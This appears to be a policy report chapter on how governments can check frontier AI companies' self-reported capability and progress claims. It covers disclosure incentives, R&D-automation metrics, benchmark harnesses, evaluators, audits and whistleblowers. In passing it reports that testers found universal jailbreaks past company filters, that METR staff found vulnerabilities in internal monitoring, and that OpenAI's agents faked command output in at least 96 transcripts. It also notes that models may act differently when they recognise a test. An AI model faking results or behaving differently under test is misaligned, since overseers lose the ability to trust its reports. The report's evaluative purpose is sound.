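Much of what governments hear from frontier developers about their models is self-reported and based on the companies' own measurements. These reports can be accurate, but each company decides what to measure and which results to share, so officials have to judge how much they can learn from a claim or from the lack of one. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually using the example of sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

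### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it, even when the quality is poor. Buyers know that a seller with good news would share it, so they assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Economists call this "unravelling".

Suppose three companies have models with 80% time horizons of nine, six and three hours. Officials know the three values but not which company has which. Each company wants to look as capable as possible, and can either publish a test result that anyone can verify or say nothing.

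1. If all three say nothing, officials assume the average of six hours for each. The company with the nine-hour model therefore gains by publishing.
2. The average of the two remaining models is 4.5 hours, so the company with the six-hour model gains by publishing too.
3. Only one company is still silent, and officials can work out that its model has a time horizon of three hours.

Officials can make this inference only if they know what the company wants them to believe. If the three companies wanted to look weak to avoid regulation, the one with the three-hour model would publish first, and officials would eventually conclude that a company that stayed silent had the nine-hour model. If a company wants both to impress investors and to reassure regulators, officials cannot tell whether it is withholding a strong result or a weak one.

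### How unravelling fails

Unravelling stops if nobody can verify the claims. The company with the three-hour model could then claim nine hours as easily as the company with the nine-hour model. Officials would have to disregard all three claims and assume six hours for each model.

It can also stop partway if disclosure harms the company, for instance because a test result would help a rival. Suppose each company would publish only if doing so raised officials' estimate of its model by more than two hours. The company with the nine-hour model would still publish. The company with the six-hour model would stay silent because publishing would raise the estimate by only 1.5 hours, from 4.5 to 6. Officials then could not distinguish it from the weakest company.

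A company may also be silent because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that a company never tested its model, and the model is equally likely to have a time horizon of nine, six or three hours. If the company has a result, it will publish nine or six and hide three. A silent company is three times as likely to have never run the test as to be hiding a bad result, so the officials' best estimate is 5.25 hours, which benefits a company hiding a three-hour result.

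Companies can avoid reporting unwelcome results by not running the tests that might produce them. California's SB 53, for example, requires summaries only of assessments that a company has carried out. Officials should therefore ask whether a company ran a test as well as what the result was.

### Vague claims and exact claims

Claims that nobody can verify may still inform officials if they and the company want similar things. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such claims become vaguer as their interests diverge. In a simple version of their model, a time horizon is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and ten hours. Officials want to estimate it accurately, while the company wants their estimate to be somewhat too high.

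| How far above the truth the company wants the estimate to be | The most informative claims that officials can believe |
|---|---|
| No difference | The exact time horizon |
| Half an hour | "Under 1.3 hours", "1.3 to 4.7 hours" or "over 4.7 hours" |
| One hour | "Under three hours" or "over three hours" |
| 2.5 hours or more | None |

If the company that wants officials to overestimate by one hour could give any exact figure, it would add an hour to the truth, and officials would stop believing its figures. It can be honest when it has only two claims to choose from, "under three hours" and "over three hours". Officials assume the middle of the range they hear, which is 1.5 hours for the first claim and 6.5 for the second. If the model's time horizon is two hours, the company would like officials to believe three, and the honest claim gets them closer to that than the false one would.

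An exact figure is no more informative than a vague one if nobody can check it and the company has a strong interest in the answer. Companies do face some checks. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and customers can try a model once it is on sale. A company can mislead people more easily by choosing a flattering measure than by lying, especially about models that only its staff can use.

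### Reasons to overstate and understate progress

Companies have reasons to make their progress look fast. If a company seems to be ahead, investors pay more for it, researchers want to work there, and policymakers are more likely to consult it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published an account of its fast progress in June 2026, when the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also used the account to urge an industry-wide pause. A claim that AI may soon improve itself supports both a high share price and a call for a pause, so officials should consider what a company might gain even from an alarming statement.

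Companies can also benefit from making their progress look slow. If a company admits that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may have to add safeguards or delay a release. Written evidence that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it. Details of how it made progress could help its rivals.

Concern about rivals has already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence for them.

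Officials should compare what a company tells different audiences. If a company tells investors that AI has transformed its research but tells a regulator that the effect is small, officials can ask it to explain both statements using the same data. A statement deserves more weight when it is likely to harm the company's interests, such as a report to a regulator that a model is close to a capability threshold.

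### The share of code written by AI

Companies often describe AI's role in their work by the share of code it writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Each company counted its own code, and the figures are 20 months apart, so they do not measure the gap between the two companies.

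Neither figure measures how much faster the engineers work. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Counting only merged code excludes some worthless output, since someone has to accept code before it is merged, but merged code can still vary greatly in value.

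Fortune also reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. However, human review of the code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which cites Amdahl's law. This is a rule for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

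Here *p* is the share of time that the sped-up part of the work used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. If engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes writing it eight times as fast, they work only about 1.5 times as fast overall. The gain is even smaller if they have to spend longer checking the code.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

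On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers a wider range of research tasks than the code share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to inform the public, outside experts and governments. That month OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it said it had built an automated research intern.

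*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal chats and other documents for July. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

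The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. It "leads" at level 4, doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

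Claude's role probably grew substantially in those six months, because only a very large error in the ratings could produce such a rise on its own. But the size of the rise is hard to interpret, since the index counts only work that meets a threshold. Suppose a quarter of the tasks each needed six human interventions in February and four in August, and the rater says that AI "leads" when a task needs fewer than five. The index would rise from zero to 25%, although people still had to step in two-thirds as often as before on those tasks.

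According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The AI rater might credit Claude with ideas that a researcher suggested in conversation and never wrote down. An official could ask Anthropic to have people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and to publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

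The 26% figure also does not mean that research is 26% faster. Suppose AI instantly did work that used to take 26% of the total time and left the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. It would be about twice as fast if AI also made the remaining work 1.5 times as fast. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's separate finding that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. The index alone might lead readers to expect a much larger effect, but it shows how quickly Claude's role was growing, which the other finding does not.

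It is unclear how well Anthropic can measure this acceleration. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, question design and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

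Anthropic's next risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's October assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A company can therefore report its measurements honestly and still give officials an unreliable estimate of how much AI is speeding up its research.

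Anthropic's September post also contained figures on oversight and safety spending. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any time. In August a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of the agents' more than one billion decisions, or over 20,000. It may also have missed some that it should have blocked. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers.

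Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July. The company warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of its effort on safety, because some safety research takes a lot of staff time but little computing power. A single week may also be unusual, so a quarterly average would be a better guide.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A company can choose which result to promote even when an independent body does the testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all of them.

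ARC Prize ran both tests. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with it.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. Astra scored 99.9%.

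The harness affected Astra's scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. Across six effort levels, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% score came from an effort level below the highest.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for using its own features. It had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official setup understated what its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. The higher score is more useful to a government official who wants to know how capable Astra is, because OpenAI's customers and staff can use the same features. The Standard score is better for comparing companies or tracking progress over time.

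Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. If OpenAI's settings had tripled Sol's score on the same games, Sol would have scored about 23%, so the rise to 99.9% would also have been very large. Astra was a major advance by either comparison, but the one in the news reports exaggerated it.

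In its launch announcement, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the Provider Adapter, Astra had used fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels. The people were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real-world work. No one can convert either score into a time horizon, so the scores don't establish whether a model has reached the eight-hour milestone.

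### How outsiders score companies' transparency

The latest independent scoring is from July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies grades from a panel of experts, based on evidence up to 3 June. The grades for information sharing were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | B− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | D |
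| DeepSeek, Mistral | D− |

The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a good grade does not mean that a company's reports are true. The grades also depend on more than disclosure. The ten indicators include companies' positions on AI safety laws and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could publish excellent data on its models and still lose marks for opposing a law.

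*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores companies' disclosure on 100 indicators. Thirteen companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 in December 2025, 17 points lower than the year before. Part of the drop may be because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

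Some of the missing information matters for tracking progress. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points on disclosure of basic facts about their models, such as size and design. Stanford HAI also says that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

The two indices also show how much a ranking depends on the method. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade for information sharing, but Anthropic was one of the companies that did not prepare a report for Stanford in 2025, so Stanford's researchers had to collect the information themselves. Officials can use an index to find gaps in what a company has published, but they have to check the company's claims in other ways.

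### Commitments that companies can rewrite

A company's promises about its future conduct are less reliable still, because it can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage severe risks as its models improve. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Semafor reported that version 3.0 had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

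The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

A serious argument for the change, which The Next Web attributes to Anthropic, is that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. That could leave the most capable models with a less careful developer. But rivals already existed when Anthropic made the original pledge, and a government that had relied on the pledge would have lost the protection it expected, even though Anthropic announced the change openly.

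A company's reports can also become harder to compare when it rewrites its policy. If it changes the definition of a capability threshold, "below the threshold" may mean something different in this year's report than in last year's. Officials should keep dated copies of each policy and record which version a report used. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain changes to their policies, but it does not stop them from weakening a promise.

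### A checklist for reading a self-report

Suppose a company announces that its new model "completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time". An official could ask:

- **What did the company count?** Ask for the list of tasks, the number of attempts and the definition of success.
- **Who did the counting?** If the company or its own model rated the results, ask for a sample that outsiders can rate again.
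- **Which setup did it use?** Record the model version, harness, reasoning effort and any human help.
- **What did it leave out?** Ask for the results of every test it ran, and which relevant tests it chose not to run.
- **Is the earlier figure comparable?** If the company says the model has improved, ask it to test the old model in the same way.
- **Who benefits if officials believe it?** Compare the claim with what the company has told investors, customers and other regulators.
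- **What else would have to be true?** If the company also claims that its research is faster, ask for evidence of the speed itself, such as how long comparable projects took before and after.

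## Checking company reports with tests, auditors and staff testimony

An official who asks a company these questions still depends on it for the answers. To check those answers, the official can ask a government institute to test the model, send outsiders to read the company's records, or talk to its staff. The official can also look at evidence the company does not control, such as the electricity its data centres use. These checks need different kinds of access and catch different mistakes.

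### How UK AISI tests hacking ability

Because its American counterpart no longer publishes assessments, UK AISI is the better guide to how a government tests a model.

The AI Security Institute tests models with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests only one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers, so the institute also built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for models to attack.

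One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Officials can use the average number of steps to see that a model is getting close before it first finishes the range.

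In May the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts (AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer version a lead this large about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. The April version could not finish it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

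Outsiders can use such results to judge a company's claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of benchmarks. UK AISI's results partly support both sides. Mythos Preview was a large advance on earlier models, but GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

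These tests need access to the model, skilled staff and a lot of computing. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Governments can also test a company's safeguards if it shares them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

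### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task under those conditions, but failing shows only that this version did not succeed with the time, tools and instructions the testers gave it. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of "Cooling Tower", and the institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who had told ministers that Anthropic's models could not complete such an attack would have had to correct the advice a month later.

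Several things can make a model look weaker than it is:

- **Too small a budget.** Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.
- **Too few attempts.** A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Even a model with a 26% success rate would do so about 5% of the time.
- **The wrong format.** OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testers who only ask questions will not learn what a model can do when it works for hours with software tools.
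- **Behaviour during tests.** A model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

Testers sometimes limit a model on purpose. For its shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate their time horizons. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests cannot show where the model would start to fail. The result suggests that the eight-hour milestone was close or already past, but six tasks are too few to settle the question, most of their lengths are estimates, and the milestone's rules call for METR's broader set of software tasks.

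A passed test can also mislead officials if they forget the test conditions. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and it did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

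Evaluators cannot test some claims with access to the model alone. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. For example, to check a company's claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, evaluators need to see the monitoring.

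### METR's reviews of company evidence

METR has had some of this deeper access. When it reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in October 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees (METR). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies offered the models they had at the time, so the exercise could cover a model with no release date.

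Reading a company's evidence can reveal errors that no model test would find. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but not the danger from a large speed-up before that point. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion.

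METR's staff have also attacked companies' internal monitoring systems to see whether they work. One employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a Redwood Research employee. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, according to METR's *Updates*.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

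- **Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.
- **Records.** METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It also received over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.
- **People.** It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
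- **Limits.** METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms. METR could state whether important redactions remained unexplained.

The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To see how much was still missing, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Whenever a company chooses the records, officials can likewise take a random sample from one source and check how much of it appears in another.

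More access would not have fixed all of the review's weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were less reliable than people. In at least 96 transcripts, OpenAI's agents had faked the output of some commands. The fakes METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out more serious ones. Companies therefore need to keep logs that their agents cannot alter.

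METR took no payment for the review, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run models. It has to protect what companies tell it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a password-like key from it and used credits worth about $600,000. In May attackers searched its systems for weaknesses while some sensitive model data was accidentally accessible. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either case. Governments that rely on outside evaluators should check the evaluators' security, because one evaluator may hold secrets from several companies.

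### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had given this access to one organisation, and OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority,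 because bank examiners work for a regulator that can impose penalties, while METR is there by invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators get access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they got less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He is right, and the difference matters because an evaluator who must say in advance what a study needs is less likely to find unexpected problems.

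| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
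| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |
| Use of conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish information from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

If Apollo started work as soon as it signed, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Officials can't yet judge what OpenAI's arrangement will produce.

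The companies and evaluators had argued about who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

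Redactions can leave readers with little evidence even if the evaluator is free to state its conclusions, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A government could reduce this problem by asking for the unredacted report in confidence, which would let it see the evidence without the company revealing it to competitors.

### Audits and who pays for them

A tester measures what a model can do, while an auditor compares a company's statements with its records and a written standard. For example, a tester might find that a model can complete a six-hour task, and an auditor would then check whether the company ran every test it had promised, reported the failures, and published a score that matches the logs. An audit can expose a selective or careless report even if every published number is accurate.

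AI auditing is still a young field. AVERI, an organisation that promotes it, started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its framework and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In a pilot with Google DeepMind, AVERI showed one way to keep a test secret from the company taking it. Google's researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy matters because a company that knew the questions could train its model on them, and because a government may want to ask questions based on classified information.

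Paying evaluators is a difficult problem. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that they need "a viable business model". Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose much more than the evaluation contract if it published findings that damaged Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

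Evaluators that take no payment, such as METR, are still not fully independent, because they cannot do this work unless companies give them access. In its Hugging Face report, METR admitted that it had considered whether its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers again, and that this had affected some editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but the company can still decide not to invite METR back.

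Some rules would help keep auditors independent of the companies they examine. An auditor could have a fixed term that the company cannot end early, disclose all its business with the company, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Companies could also pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire auditors. They would pay about the same for audits but would no longer choose their auditors. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and few organisations can currently carry out these audits.

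One measure under discussion could worsen this shortage. Reuters reports that companies considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. Applying it only to individual staff would be enough to protect trade secrets, and governments would keep evaluators that can compare companies.

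### Interviews with staff

Company staff know things that no document records, such as which results surprised them and which tests they wanted to run but could not. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that governments learn about frontier AI through structured interviews with these staff, in which officials ask each person the same prepared questions so that they can compare the answers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests regular interviews with researchers to verify any limits that governments might impose on AI research.

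Interviewers learn more by asking staff about recent events than about general impressions, because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. For example, they can ask "What was the last task you finished, and which parts did the AI do?" instead of "How much more productive are you?" Answers about specific tasks are also easier to compare with records.

If a company picks the staff whom officials interview, officials may hear only from people who are well informed and well prepared. Suppose officials instead interview ten staff at random, and all of them answer frankly. If 20% of staff know that an internal model has passed an important test, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will know. If only 5% know, the chance falls to 40%, so officials should also interview the teams most likely to know.

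Interviews cost little compared with model tests, but they need the company's cooperation or a legal power to question staff. They also fail when people are afraid to speak. In October 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders. Companies could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and with whom.

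People may also reveal more under oath. In a trial involving Altman, a witness named Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group notes that few details are available about when or why. Trials happen too rarely, and too long after the events, to be a regular source.

### Protection for whistleblowers

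Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company has decided not to report. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear legal protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, because both can reveal more than developers disclose.

The laws differ in whom they protect and what a person may report:

- **California.** SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
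- **European Union.** The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has a channel through which they can contact it directly.
- **United States.** The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of security weaknesses and of a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, as well as breaches of federal law.

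These protections are meant to expose danger and wrongdoing, so they help little in tracking ordinary progress. Suppose a Californian engineer knows that an unreleased model has passed the eight-hour milestone. SB 53 protects her if she tells the state only if she reasonably believes that this creates a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law. She might also have to hire a lawyer to find out whether her work is covered.

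A single report from a staff member may be mistaken, or the person making it may have a grievance. Officials should treat it as a reason to request particular documents, without identifying the person in the request. They cannot conclude much from a lack of reports, because staff may know of nothing serious or may be too frightened to speak.

### Power, chips and hiring

Officials can learn something about a company without its cooperation. Frontier training needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and many specialised chips. Barnett notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced ones. Officials can compare planning documents, grid connections, satellite images and sales records with what a company says about its training plans.

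Officials can use a data centre's power supply to estimate the most computing it could do. A site with 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the company achieves 40% of that, the site could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show how the company uses the site, because training a model, doing research and answering customers' questions would all use similar amounts of electricity.

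Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide for officials to work out a model's abilities from its power use. Records of chip sales may also omit smuggled chips.

Hiring can reveal a change of direction. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so Barnett thinks others would probably notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. Job advertisements are less informative about automation, because a company that stops hiring junior engineers may be replacing them with AI or saving money, and one that hires more may need people to check what the AI produces.

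The traces a project leaves outside the company are cheap to collect and hard for the company to influence. They help officials find a large project that nobody has reported, but officials need other evidence to learn what the project has achieved.

### Testing a claim that AI does a quarter of the research

Suppose a company announces that AI does a quarter of its research, and an official can make only three checks. The official first asks what the claim means. The company replies that AI systems "led" 25% of research tasks between July and September, using the definition of "led" in Anthropic's index.

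A useful check must be likely to give a different result if the claim is false. Power use fails this requirement, because the data centres would use about as much electricity if the true share were 5%. A benchmark is not much better, because a high score would show only that the AI could do the work. The official chooses these three instead:

| Check | Expected result if the claim is true | Result that would count against it |
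|---|---|---|
| Auditors pick 200 tasks at random from the full list and rate them without seeing the company's ratings | About 50 led by AI | Fewer than 38 |
| Auditors look up the logs of tasks that the company rated as led by AI | Long periods of work without human direction | People redirecting the AI every few minutes in most of the tasks |
| Officials ask 60 randomly chosen researchers about the last task they finished | About 15 led by AI | Fewer than 8 |

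The limits allow for bad luck. If the true share were 25%, the auditors would find fewer than 38 tasks only about 2% of the time, and the interviewers would hear of fewer than eight only about 1% of the time. The official should set the limits before seeing any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

The auditors should also estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Suppose AI led 25% of the tasks, and those would have taken one hour on average, while the others would have taken four. AI would then have done only about 8% of the work, so the company's announcement would mislead people even though its count was correct.

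The interviews are important because they do not depend on the company's files. Suppose the ratings, logs and interviews each have a 60% chance of exposing a false claim. If these checks failed independently, a false claim would survive all three about 6% of the time. But if the company had left failed projects off its list, the auditors might miss the problem in both the ratings and the logs. Only the interviews could then expose the false claim, and it would survive 40% of the time.

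The auditors need the task list and the logs, and the interviewers need permission to choose whom they speak to. If the company will not provide the full task list, the official can still hold the interviews, but should describe the 25% to ministers as the company's unverified figure.

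## Estimating a milestone date from measured trends

Once officials have checked what today's models can do, they can estimate when a later model will reach a milestone. The simplest way is to find a measurement that has grown at a fairly steady rate and extend the trend. For software work, forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon. The calculation is short, but its result is no more reliable than the measurement it uses.

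### How METR measures a time horizon

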